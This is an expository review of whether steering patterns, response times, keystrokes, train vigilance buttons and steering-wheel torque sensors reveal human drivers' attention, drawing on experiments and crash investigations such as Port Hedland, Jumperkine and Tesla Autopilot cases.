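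The drivers in the second experiment were told to keep a steady position, which may explain some of the conflict. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* (Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues, 2022) treats the conflict as unresolved.

In *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal*, Li, Markkula and colleagues (2018) compared arousal and gaze directly. They recorded 27 people driving behind another car on a straight simulated city road. In the hardest task, the drivers heard a new number every 2.25 seconds and had to repeat the one from two places earlier. The researchers measured arousal from sweat-related changes in how well the skin conducts electricity.

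The arousal measure rose by about 45 per cent and the sideways spread of gaze fell by about 39 per cent as soon as this task began. The increase in small steering reversals became statistically significant about 5 seconds later, and the drop in SDLP after about 12 seconds. Both explanations predict this order, but it supports them only weakly, because a noisier measure takes longer to show a significant change even if it starts to change at the same time.

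Li and colleagues also found that recordings with high arousal were not especially likely to show a narrow gaze, and they conclude that a mental task affects steering by two partly separate routes. Their preferred model predicted SDLP from small reversals and gaze together, but it accounted for 42 per cent of the variation, barely more than the 41 per cent for either one alone. They also did not control arousal or gaze separately, so these results are correlations. There is better evidence against an explanation based only on gaze, from two experiments they cite. In one, weaving fell without any narrowing of gaze, and in the other it fell while the experimenters controlled where drivers looked.

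A mental task doesn't always steady the car. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* cites studies in which mental load reduced steering corrections, and notes that the effect seems to depend on the person and the task. *Dissecting Driver Behaviors Under Cognitive, Emotional, Sensorimotor, and Mixed Stressors* reports that a mental task worsened steering in a study of 59 drivers, measured by the average size of the wheel angle. That measure includes every turn of the wheel, so it isn't directly comparable with SDLP or a count of small reversals.

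It is also unclear how dangerous a mental task is while driving. Nilsson and colleagues report that drivers under mental load respond more slowly to repeated artificial signals and adapt less well to traffic signs. But their braking seems unaffected when the car ahead stops unexpectedly, and several studies of everyday driving have found no increase in crashes or near-crashes among drivers talking on the phone. Tighter lane keeping may therefore indicate cognitive distraction without indicating immediate danger.

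### Mind wandering

A researcher who sets a mental task knows exactly when it starts and stops, but mind wandering has no such markers. Even if a driver reports mind wandering when interrupted, the researcher doesn't know when it began, so the preceding 30 seconds of steering may include 25 seconds of attentive driving.

Li and colleagues found that SDLP and the rate of small reversals did not work well over periods shorter than 10 seconds, because a car often takes longer than that to drift one way and come back. Neither measure therefore has enough data to describe a five-second episode of mind wandering.

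Steering studies may also report differences between people rather than the changes within one person that a detector must pick up. In *Measuring the effects of mind wandering in people with insomnia*, participants drove a simulator during a mind-wandering task. Those who scored higher on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking, weaved less. The correlation with SDLP was −0.36, so the scores accounted for about 13 per cent of its variation. This doesn't show that any of the participants steered differently when their minds wandered.

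Mind wandering probably doesn't steady the car as counting backwards does. Counting takes effort and raises arousal, whereas a driver on an empty road may start daydreaming because nothing demands their attention. Nilsson and colleagues report that alpha waves, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, increase during both mind wandering and mental fatigue. Mind wandering could therefore be closer to fatigue, in which case drivers should make fewer small steering corrections. But alpha waves have also increased in drivers doing mental tasks, so this evidence is inconclusive. If lane keeping is automatic, steering might not change at all.

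### Steering entropy in everyday driving

In the experiments so far, researchers used simulators and told drivers when to be distracted. Kondoh, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Preliminary Evaluation of Real-time Steering Entropy for Monitoring Driver State*, applied a version of steering entropy to recordings of 18 people's everyday driving in the United States. The method uses the first 20 minutes of a trip to set a baseline for the driver's steering, then calculates how far later steering departs from it. Only 263 of more than 2,300 trips were long enough, and they totaled 190 hours.

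The researchers watched video of 222 moments with high entropy and recorded what the driver was doing. The main categories were:

| What the video showed | Share of high-entropy cases |
|---|---|
| Reduced alertness | 30% |
| Phone call | 26% |
| Talking | 13% |
| Looking aside | 8% |
| Using navigation controls | 4% |
| Reaching for food or drink | 4% |
| Irritation | 4% |

The same signal thus appears in both drowsy drivers and drivers on the phone, as the 2005 results would suggest. The other categories included singing, touching the body and driving with one hand, and the published breakdown has no category for drivers who were paying attention.

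These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers did not also watch randomly chosen moments with normal entropy. If these people spent 39 per cent of all their driving time talking or on the phone, finding them doing so in 39 per cent of the high-entropy cases would not link high entropy to those activities. Watching those moments would also have shown how many calls and drowsy periods the method missed. Kondoh and colleagues found that reduced alertness made up a larger share of the cases on longer drives, but only 16 cases came after two and a half hours.

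*Detailed investigation of real-time steering entropy sensitivity in calling events* (2015), a related study of 18 drivers from the same research project, started from the calls instead. The method detected more than 80 per cent of handheld calls within 300 seconds of their start. This looks better than chance. If the 222 moments were all the high-entropy events in 190 hours, there were about 1.2 an hour, so only about one five-minute period in ten would contain one. The comparison assumes that the two studies used similar thresholds.

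Five minutes is a long wait, though, because many calls would be over by then. A handheld call also takes a hand off the wheel, so the result doesn't show that steering can be used to detect the effect of conversation alone.

### When traffic or cruise control changes the signal

An indicator of distraction is of limited use if ordinary driving conditions change it just as much. Two analyses of one simulator experiment tested whether measures taken from the body have this problem. Drivers could turn adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, on or off. Some drives included adding two-digit numbers, and the traffic and roadworks varied.

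Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, studied where 29 of these drivers looked. The drivers directed 73.3 per cent of their gaze at the centre of the road in drives with additions, and 76.1 per cent in drives without them. Cruise control had a larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the share from 71.9 to 75.8 per cent. A driver who switched it on while distracted could therefore appear undistracted.

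Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Are Electrodermal Activity-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction Robust*, found a similar problem with skin conductance in 28 drivers. All three of their indicators rose with distraction and fell with cruise control, and two also changed with traffic conditions. In light traffic, undistracted drivers had 5.7 brief rises in conductance a minute without cruise control and 4.5 with it. Distracted drivers using cruise control had 5.4, fewer than undistracted drivers without it. Some of this difference may reflect when drivers chose to switch cruise control on.

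Neither analysis tested steering measures. A car can still record these under cruise control, because the driver still steers. But if arousal affects how quickly drivers correct small errors, and cruise control lowers arousal, small corrections could become rarer even in a driver who is neither drowsy nor distracted. A baseline recorded without cruise control may then be wrong when cruise control is on.

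### What a steady trace can rule out

The table shows how each state is likely to change a driver's steering compared with their own normal steering on the same road.

| State | Small corrections | Large corrections | SDLP | Steering entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Fewer | More | Higher | Probably higher |
| Looking away from the road | Varies | More | Higher or unchanged | Higher |
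| Mental task with eyes on the road | Usually more | Little change | Usually lower or unchanged | Higher or unchanged |
| Mind wandering | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

If a recording shows little weaving and few large corrections on a road that regularly requires corrections, the driver probably wasn't close to sleep or looking away for long periods. Either is still possible, though. Drivers in Kountouriotis's study searched a low screen without weaving more, and some drivers in Ingre's experiment weaved little even when they rated themselves as fighting sleep.

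It is even harder to tell from the recording whether the driver was thinking about the road. Low SDLP is slightly more likely during a demanding mental task, but the difference is too small to show that a driver was doing such a task. In Li's experiment, the hardest task lowered SDLP by about 3.5 centimetres on average, while the standard deviation across all recordings was 7.7 centimetres. If SDLP roughly follows a bell curve, a random recording made during that task would show less weaving than a random recording of plain driving about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Comparing recordings of the same driver raises this to only about 66 per cent.

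Steadier steering can also come with slower reactions. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, all participants kept their lane less precisely as the bends became more variable. Those who expected distracting items that did not appear lost less precision than the others but were slower to brake.

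## What does the timing of button presses and keystrokes show?

A steering sensor takes a reading many times a second, even while the driver holds the wheel still, whereas a button or key leaves a record only when someone presses it. If the record also includes when each signal appeared, an analyst can calculate how long the person took to respond.

*Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* traces the study of unusually slow responses back to Bills. He found that people doing a repetitive mental task occasionally took more than twice their average time to respond, and did so more often as the task went on. He called these pauses "blocks" and thought they were short rests that counteracted fatigue. Bertelson and Joffe found that responses got slower and less accurate before a block and improved after it, which gives his explanation some support. Broadbent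 thought that during a block the person's attention had shifted to something irrelevant. Response time alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right for any particular pause.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

The standard way to count such pauses is the psychomotor vigilance test. *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* describes a typical version. For ten minutes the participant watches a rectangle on a screen. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter starts inside the rectangle, and the participant presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. A press before the counter starts, or within 100 milliseconds (ms) of its start, counts as a false start, because nobody can see the counter and react that fast. The random intervals stop participants from pressing in a rhythm without looking.

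By convention, a response slower than 500 ms is a lapse. Suppose someone's first ten response times are 250, 270, 260, 290, 255, 610, 265, 280, 300 and 720 ms. The mean is 350 ms, the median is 275 ms, and two responses are lapses. Another person could have the same mean and no lapses by taking between 340 and 360 ms every time. The first person is usually faster, but two of their ten responses were slow enough to matter. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 8 metres in 275 ms and 22 metres in 720 ms.

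The median doesn't reflect the lapses, and a single long lapse can inflate the mean. If the 720 ms response had been a ten-second failure to respond, the mean would have jumped to 1,278 ms and the median would still be 275 ms. Many researchers therefore report the number of lapses together with response speed, which is one divided by the response time. The ten-second failure would lower the average speed by only about 4 per cent. *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, a 2024 experiment on docking a spacecraft by hand, used these two measures because they are very sensitive to lack of sleep.

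Losing part of a night's sleep can also have an effect. Abe reviews an experiment that used a similar test, in which a light comes on every three seconds for 40 minutes and the participant has to respond each time. Nine healthy adults missed more lights after one night of four hours' sleep. The effect of sleep loss varies in size between people. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* sorted 160 participants into groups by how badly their attention suffered, using five tests between 16 and 24 hours after they woke up.

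Very long response times probably reflect sleep. According to *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, a response that takes more than three seconds has a 95 per cent chance of occurring with the eyes closed, while one faster than 500 ms has a more than 95 per cent chance of occurring with them open. A quick press is therefore good evidence that someone was awake and could see. It is very little evidence of what they were thinking about, because the test only requires them to notice that a counter has started.

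### Adding a button to the drive

The test interrupts other work, so driving researchers use a lighter version called the detection response task. The participant drives with a small button attached to a finger and presses it whenever a light comes on or a motor vibrates against the skin. The signals come every few seconds and are unrelated to the road. Slow or missing responses suggest that driving and whatever else the person is doing leave little attention to spare.

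Boer's four drivers pressed a button in response to a light. Answering questions slowed their responses by 15 per cent, but their average response time stayed far below 500 ms, so a researcher who counted only lapses (responses slower than 500 ms) might have missed the effect.

A slow press while driving is ambiguous in a way it isn't in the laboratory test. A driver may respond late because of a phone call, or because a child has just stepped towards the kerb. In the second case, the delay is a sign of attention to the road. Pressing the button is also an extra task that may change how the person drives.

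### When fast presses are the warning sign

If someone has to press a key almost continuously, unusually quick presses can indicate inattention. In the sustained attention to response task, participants press a key whenever a common item appears, but must hold back or press a different key for a rare one. After many identical presses, people start to respond out of habit, before they have looked properly.

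Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht (2024), in *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks*, review attempts to detect this habit from timing alone. In an experiment by Smallwood and colleagues, 22 students responded faster before errors and before episodes of mind wandering that they hadn't noticed. McVay and Kane then analysed data from 386 people and found that speeding up again predicted errors but did not consistently predict mind wandering. A later experiment by Polychroni and colleagues found no timing pattern that predicted whether people were on task. Henríquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a sudden slowing just before people reported that their minds had wandered.

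Variability in response times may indicate inattention better than average speed does. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* summarises several studies in which response times varied more when people reported thinking about something else, while the average did not consistently rise or fall. Inattention could have this effect if it produces both quick, habitual presses and occasional very slow ones. For example, three responses of 200 ms and three of 400 ms have the same average as six of 300 ms, but a larger spread.

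deBettencourt, Keene and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time triggering reveals concurrent lapses of attention and working memory*, used response times to choose when to test people. Each display contained six coloured shapes, all circles or all squares, and the participant pressed one key for circles and another for squares. Nine displays in ten were circles. Now and then the computer asked for the colours of all six shapes in the display that had just disappeared.

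The computer chose these moments as follows:

1. It kept a running mean and standard deviation of the participant's response times.
2. After each response it averaged the latest three.
3. If that average was more than one standard deviation faster or slower than the running mean, it tested the participant's memory of the next display.

In the stricter of two versions, with 23 people, the computer tested memory only if the participant had made no errors in the responses leading up to the test or on the tested display. Participants remembered 2.10 of the six colours after a run of fast presses and 2.26 after a run of slow ones. So the speed of the presses gave some information about attention even when all the presses were correct.

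The difference is small, about 7 per cent, and it comes from the extremes that the computer was set to detect. In an earlier experiment, deBettencourt and colleagues compared memory with response time for every correct response that preceded a memory test. The correlations averaged 0.01 in one group and 0.03 in the other, so a single response time was practically useless for predicting memory. The effect also depended on the kind of memory. When all six shapes had the same colour and participants had to pick its exact shade, they did equally well after fast and slow presses.

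### How detection falls over a long watch

Performance tends to get worse the longer people have to keep watching for something, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test, people respond more slowly and lapse more often towards the end. When people are watching for rare events, the main problem is that they miss more of them.

In the first experiment by deBettencourt and colleagues, the task had four blocks, and accuracy on the rare squares fell by about 4 percentage points per block in one group and 5 in the other.

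Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss such a decline. Across all 50 participants, accuracy was 96 per cent on the circles and 50 per cent on the squares. Since circles made up nine displays in ten, overall accuracy was about 91 per cent, and a person could score 90 per cent by pressing the circle key every time without looking.

### Keystrokes in ordinary work

Without giving the person an extra task, software can log how long each key stays down, the gap before the next press and how often the person deletes something. It can also record how quickly a mouse moves and how directly it reaches its target. Fatigue might slow any of these actions or make them less regular.

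One experiment that Shelat and colleagues review came fairly close to normal computer use. Franklin and colleagues had people read a passage one word at a time, pressing the spacebar after each word. If a reader's average time per word over the last ten words fell below 55 per cent of their running average, the computer classified them as inattentive. For someone who normally spends 300 ms on a word, the threshold would be 165 ms, or about 360 words a minute. A ten-word average between 130 and 175 per cent of the running average counted as attentive.

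The computer's classifications predicted mind wandering when it interrupted readers to ask what they were thinking about. Fast runs also predicted lower scores on a comprehension test, including in a group that the computer never interrupted. But hurrying could have lowered scores whether or not readers' minds had wandered, because it left less time for each word.

Free typing is much less uniform than pressing one key after each word, and many things besides attention affect its timing. Suppose a typist leaves 200 ms between keystrokes in familiar words and 350 ms in technical terms. The average gap is 230 ms if a fifth of the keystrokes are in technical terms, and 275 ms if half are. That is a 20 per cent increase caused by harder text, but a program that compares only averages might classify the typist as tired.

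People get faster as they learn a task, which can hide a slowdown from fatigue. Comparing each person with their own past performance removes the difference between fast and slow typists, but it doesn't remove this improvement. The time a mouse movement takes also depends on the screen layout, because a small, distant button takes longer to reach than a large one nearby.

The equipment also adds delays. The researchers in the docking experiment built a special button box and checked it against an external sensor, but their recorded times were still off by 9 ms on average, mainly because the image took time to appear on the screen. A constant 9 ms error hardly matters for counting lapses, and it cancels out when someone is compared with their own baseline on the same machine. That baseline may no longer apply if they change keyboards or work over a slow remote connection.

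A long gap in the log is harder still to interpret. The person may have fallen asleep, answered the phone or stopped to think about a difficult sentence. The time someone spends before approving a machine's decision is ambiguous in the same way. Shelat and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on response times work only within monotonous tasks, and suggest that other methods may suit driving and reading better.

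### Train vigilance devices

Railways have long required drivers to prove that they are still there. According to Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net*, the earliest devices used a foot pedal that the driver had to hold down. If the driver released it for more than a few seconds, the train sounded a warning and then braked. A block of wood or the weight of a sleeping driver's leg could keep the pedal down, much as a hand can rest on the wheel of a car that steers itself.

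Later devices require the driver to respond. If the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while, a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and finally the train brakes. Pressing a button before the brakes apply restarts the countdown. This requirement should be harder to meet by accident, but investigators have found several drivers who kept pressing the button while failing to notice what was in front of them.

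One such case occurred on 2 March 2024 near Port Hedland in Western Australia, where two iron ore trains were queuing to unload before dawn. The first moved up and stopped. The driver of the second set off after it, intending to stop 200 metres behind. On this locomotive the light came on after 70 seconds without an input, the tone started at 75 seconds and the emergency brake applied at 90. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the next few minutes from the train's recorder, and the ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) gives these times:

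| Time | Event | Seconds since last input | Distance to train ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:33:28 | Driver presses button | 80 | 543 m |
| 04:34:49 | Driver presses button | 78 | 472 m |
| 04:36:08 | Driver presses button | 79 | 304 m |
| 04:37:28 | Driver presses button | 80 | 47 m |
| 04:37:42 | Collision at 12 km/h | 14 | 0 m |

The driver, who was unhurt, remembered first applying power but nothing between setting the train in motion and the impact, and had no memory of the four alerts. The recorder also shows that they moved the throttle up to half power three seconds after the first press, so they were using more than just the button around that time.

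The ATSB concluded that the driver had pressed the button without awareness, in a state of reduced alertness that may have included a microsleep. Forgetting an action doesn't prove that someone was unaware of it at the time, but an aware driver with more than 30 years' experience would presumably have braked with 47 metres left. The driver was on a fourth consecutive night shift and had been sleeping badly.

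The driver also could not have warned anyone, because they reported feeling wide awake before the collision. Leach writes in *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*, for the British rail safety body RSSB, that people who drift off for a couple of seconds don't know they have done so. He adds that rail accidents caused by microsleeps are rare.

A more serious collision happened at Jumperkine, also in Western Australia, at about 2 a.m. on 24 December 2019. A freight train had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. It then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing and hit a stationary grain train, killing the freight train's driver. The ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) attributes the driver's performance to fatigue. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver's only recorded action was pressing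 the vigilance button. The driver last pressed it roughly 19 seconds before the train passed the signal.

### Why the devices accept a drowsy driver

The devices' timing is part of the problem. At Port Hedland, the driver had 20 seconds between the light and the emergency brake. The Jumperkine locomotive had a shorter cycle but the same 20-second gap, with the light after 40 seconds and the brake after 60. Microsleeps are usually defined as lasting up to 15 seconds, so a driver could sleep through most of the warning, wake up and still press in time. A single microsleep will therefore hardly ever stop the train. New Zealand's transport accident investigators, TAIC, asked the operator Tranz Rail to change its vigilance device to protect better against short microsleeps, and the company agreed.

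With practice, pressing the Jumperkine button becomes automatic. A driver who touches no other control and responds five seconds after the light would press it 80 times an hour. After a collision at Beresfield in 1997, researchers at Monash University interviewed freight drivers and filmed them in their cabs. According to the ATSB, some drivers said they had pressed an imaginary button in their car on the way home, or on a sleeping partner.

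Drivers in the Monash study also pressed before the light came on, which meant they didn't have to look for it. The researchers attributed this to the fixed cycle, whose rhythm a driver can learn. The Jumperkine locomotive also had a fixed cycle and apparently didn't limit early presses, but there was no sign in its recorder data that the driver often pressed early.

Random intervals would make early pressing less useful. After Port Hedland, the operator BHP proposed random intervals and a requirement to use different controls for successive responses. But the rail regulator in New South Wales argued in a 2006 report that random timing may not solve the problem, since drivers respond automatically to the alert itself. The ATSB knows of no experiment comparing fixed and random cycles.

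Response times may give warning of reduced attention, but these devices do not act on them. Early in the Jumperkine journey, the driver usually pressed while only the light was on. In the last 35 minutes, most presses came after the tone had started. Pacific National, which operated the train, had seen the same pattern four months earlier at Beckwith, where a different driver responded only to the tone in the minutes before passing a red signal, probably while asleep. At Port Hedland, all four presses came 8 to 10 seconds after the light came on and 3 to 5 seconds after the tone started.

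All of those Port Hedland presses would count as lapses in the psychomotor vigilance test. But train drivers aren't told to press as fast as possible, and a driver who is busy watching the track may wait to respond to the light until the tone sounds. Investigators also looked at these records because something had gone wrong, so the records don't show how often drivers respond late on uneventful nights. Without that rate, we can't tell how many false alarms a detector based on late presses would produce.

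### Able to respond, or following the situation?

A vigilance device tests whether a driver can respond, but a railway also needs to know whether the driver is following the situation. The ATSB quotes a 1998 analysis by Multer and colleagues for the US Federal Railroad Administration, which sets out the four combinations of activity and attention. The table adds what each combination is likely to mean in a train cab.

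| | Driver is attending to the line | Driver is not attending to the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Device detects activity** | Normal driving | Habitual presses keep the train running, as at Jumperkine |
| **Device detects no activity** | An alert driver with nothing to adjust gets a reminder | The train brakes unless the driver responds |

The device works well when a driver has collapsed or left the cab. It can't detect the case at the top right, because the correct response is the same whatever is happening on the line. At Jumperkine, the driver could press the button correctly without knowing what the signals showed.

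Laboratory recordings of brain activity suggest how someone can keep responding in this state. Shelat and colleagues cite work by Smallwood and colleagues in which the brain's electrical response to each item could be weaker shortly before people reported mind wandering. They were still doing the task but apparently processing less of what they saw.

Linking the alert to a real event doesn't necessarily help. In 2010, a freight train in Cumbria, England, ran backwards out of control. British investigators found that its driver had been using the controls less and less while cancelling warnings more often. Some warnings came from the vigilance device and others from the automatic warning system, which alerts drivers to signals ahead. The driver could cancel both with a simple, practised action.

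Automation is likely to make pressing the vigilance button a larger share of what a train driver does. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, warn that automation moves drivers from controlling the train to supervising it, which people find hard to do for long periods. A supervising driver makes fewer throttle and brake adjustments, which have to suit the speed limit and the gradient, whereas the button only has to be pressed before the train brakes automatically.

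## What do hands on the wheel prove when the car steers itself?

In a partially automated car, a motor makes the small steering corrections that the driver used to make. SDLP, the measure of weaving, therefore reflects how well the software keeps the lane, and the number of steering reversals reflects how often the motor changed direction.

Because the driver still has to supervise, carmakers needed another way to check on them. Many chose steering-torque detection, which infers that a driver is engaged from the turning force their hands apply to the wheel. Tesla relied on it for Autopilot, its system for steering and speed control. Some Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo models used it too, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

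### How torque detection works

Torque is the part of a force that acts along the direction of turning, multiplied by its distance from the centre of rotation. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the driver of a 2020 Tesla Model 3 has to move the wheel before the sensors register a hand.

A hand can rest on the wheel without applying any torque. Suppose it presses down on the rim of an upright wheel, 0.18 metres from the centre, with a force of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. At three o'clock it applies 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 newton metres of torque. At twelve o'clock it applies none, because the force points straight at the centre. Two hands resting with equal force at nine and three o'clock also apply no net torque, because they push the wheel in opposite directions. A driver with both hands in a sensible position may therefore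 get a warning to hold the wheel.

In 2017 the NTSB wrote that the weight of the hands was enough to register. It qualified this in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), after Tesla explained that a light touch sometimes produces no reading. Some other cars have capacitive sensors, which detect touch electrically. These should miss fewer resting hands, but they too show only that hands are touching the wheel.

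In ordinary driving, a steering correction has to go in the right direction, by about the right amount and at about the right time, and a driver who isn't looking at the road can't keep that up for long. A tug that is enough to register on a torque sensor can come at any time and in either direction, so the driver can produce it without looking at the road. According to the NTSB, Autopilot also restarted its warning timer when the driver used the indicator, changed the cruise speed or pressed a button on the wheel.

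### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned across its path. The car passed under the trailer, and its driver died. The NTSB calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry, but he neither braked nor steered. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

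Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected torque from the driver seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It also displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those messages were followed by a chime. The matching counts suggest that he touched the wheel mainly in response to the warnings. His hands may have been on the wheel for longer, since a light touch might not have registered.

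The timing of the warnings allowed this. Above 45 mph, the car waited one to five minutes before the first warning, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it gave none, except in some bends. The driver once went nearly six minutes without the car detecting any torque on the steering wheel.

The second crash happened on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between a motorway and an exit, accelerated, and hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died in hospital. The NTSB found that a game had been active on his phone during the trip and concluded that it had probably distracted him. The phone's logs couldn't show whether he was holding it at the moment of impact.

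| | Williston | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Autopilot time with torque detected | About 1% | About 66% |
| Warnings to hold the wheel | Seven, six of them followed by a chime | Two, one of them followed by a sound |
| Last recorded input before the crash | Cruise speed raised 1 minute 51 seconds before | Torque until about 6 seconds before |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

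Comparing the Mountain View and Williston drivers suggests that torque is a poor measure of attention. Autopilot detected torque for a share of the time nearly 60 times as large for the Mountain View driver, and it gave no warning in the last 15 minutes of his drive. Yet his phone used data at a rate consistent with online play for most of that period. We don't know how his attention varied from minute to minute, so some of the torque may have come while he was watching the road, but the torque readings gave little sign of a problem.

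The system also could not have reacted to the final lapse. On that road, with another car ahead, it allowed three minutes without torque on the wheel before the first warning. The car began to steer out of its lane about six seconds before the crash.

The same driver's earlier trips contain better evidence of attention. On 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot steered left in what appears to have been the same area, and each time the driver steered back to the right within two seconds. It is hard to correct a specific error in time without watching. Steering can therefore still show attention under partial automation, but mainly when the automation makes a mistake that the driver has to correct, and a reliable system makes few such mistakes.

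### Recommendations, shorter timers and a recall

After the Williston crash, the NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The board can't compel companies to act, but in recommendation H-17-42 it asked BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo to find a more effective way to sense engagement in their partially automated cars and to alert drivers who lacked it. By February 2020 only Tesla had not formally replied, which the NTSB classed as an unacceptable response.

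Tesla told investigators that it had changed the timing of its warnings. By the 2020 report, the first warning came after 60 seconds without torque on the wheel at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds and a sound after 30.

A hands-off timer, even one set to 10 seconds, will rarely catch the lapse that leads to a particular crash. The NTSB found that the critical events took less than 10 seconds in all four Autopilot crashes it had investigated. It also cited a finding by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that drivers usually have less than 3 seconds to notice and react to a developing crash. At best, a timer discourages long periods of inattention, so that fewer drivers are looking away when something goes wrong.

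NHTSA had opened its own investigation after Williston. It closed the case in 2017 without finding a defect, but reserved the right to act later. After a second investigation, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but issued a software update with more prominent warnings and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

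In April 2024 NHTSA reported that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed too.

### Torque and camera systems on the same road

The *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022) from the American Automobile Association (AAA) describes a road test of four cars. A Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester monitored the driver with an infrared camera, while a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on steering wheel input. The testers drove them in traffic on a road with a 65 mph limit.

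Autoblog (2022) reports that when a tester looked down with their hands off the wheel, the camera systems gave a warning in under 10 seconds on average. The steering-wheel systems took nearly a minute, in which a car at 65 mph covers almost a mile. Kazmierczak (2022), in *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, adds that the cameras' warnings were more persistent, but that neither type of system switched off the automation when the driver stayed distracted. AAA's testers also tried to fool the systems and succeeded with both types, though the cameras were harder to fool.

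AAA recommends cameras over steering-wheel monitoring. Cameras warned testers about 50 seconds sooner, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the testers had their hands off the wheel. A torque sensor can detect a lack of torque within a second or two, so most of the delay came from the timer the makers chose. If a driver tugged the wheel now and then while looking at a phone, a torque system might never give a warning, whatever its timer.

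The makers had a reason to choose long timers. Suppose a driver's resting hands produce detectable torque at random, once every 20 seconds on average. About 47 per cent of the gaps will be longer than 15 seconds, but only 5 per cent will be longer than 60, so a short timer would give this driver frequent false warnings. To avoid these, the system has to wait longer when holding the wheel produces detectable torque less reliably.

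### A month of reminders

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how drivers respond to these warnings in everyday use. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them driving for a month. Autopilot did not yet use the cars' driver-facing camera for monitoring.

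The car first gave a silent reminder, flashing a blue light and displaying a message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, the car usually sounded a tone within about 15 seconds. After further tones, it slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. The researchers recorded how the drivers stopped them:

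| Response | Share of reminders |
|---|---|
| Moved the wheel by hand | 63% |
| Moved the wheel with another body part, such as a knee | 3% |
| Turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel | 14% |
| Pressed a stalk beside the steering wheel | 0.5% |
| Could not be determined | 19% |

In 52 per cent of the silent reminders for which the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so as a test of whether hands are on the wheel, these reminders were false alarms. The same was true of 31 of the 46 longer sequences with clear video, and of eight of the nine that ended in a lockout.

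It is harder to judge whether the reminders were also false alarms about attention. In the 10 seconds before a silent reminder, drivers looked at the road or mirrors about 77 per cent of the time and spent about 26 per cent of it on something unrelated to driving, such as a phone or food. During the reminder, the share of time looking at the road fell to 56 per cent, because drivers glanced at the central screen, where the message appeared.

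The drivers' behaviour changed over the month. These are the researchers' estimates:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Longer warning sequences per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Drivers were learning how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to stop a warning before it became unpleasant. Around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares they spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. They took about as long as before to put a hand back on the wheel, but let go about a second sooner once the reminder ended.

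The share of reminders that were false alarms fell during the same period. Both hands were off the wheel for only 20 per cent of reminders in week 1, but for 57 per cent by week 4. This was because hands-off driving had become more common, which raises the positive predictive value of any detector that looks for it, and not because the sensor had become more accurate. Someone who judged the system only by the share of its warnings that were correct would have thought things were improving when the drivers were getting worse.

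The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The researchers analysed only the moments around reminders, so their figures don't describe whole trips.

### Inputs made to avoid an alert

Once people have to give an input to avoid an alert, they give it for that purpose. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if a car trains drivers to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge it.

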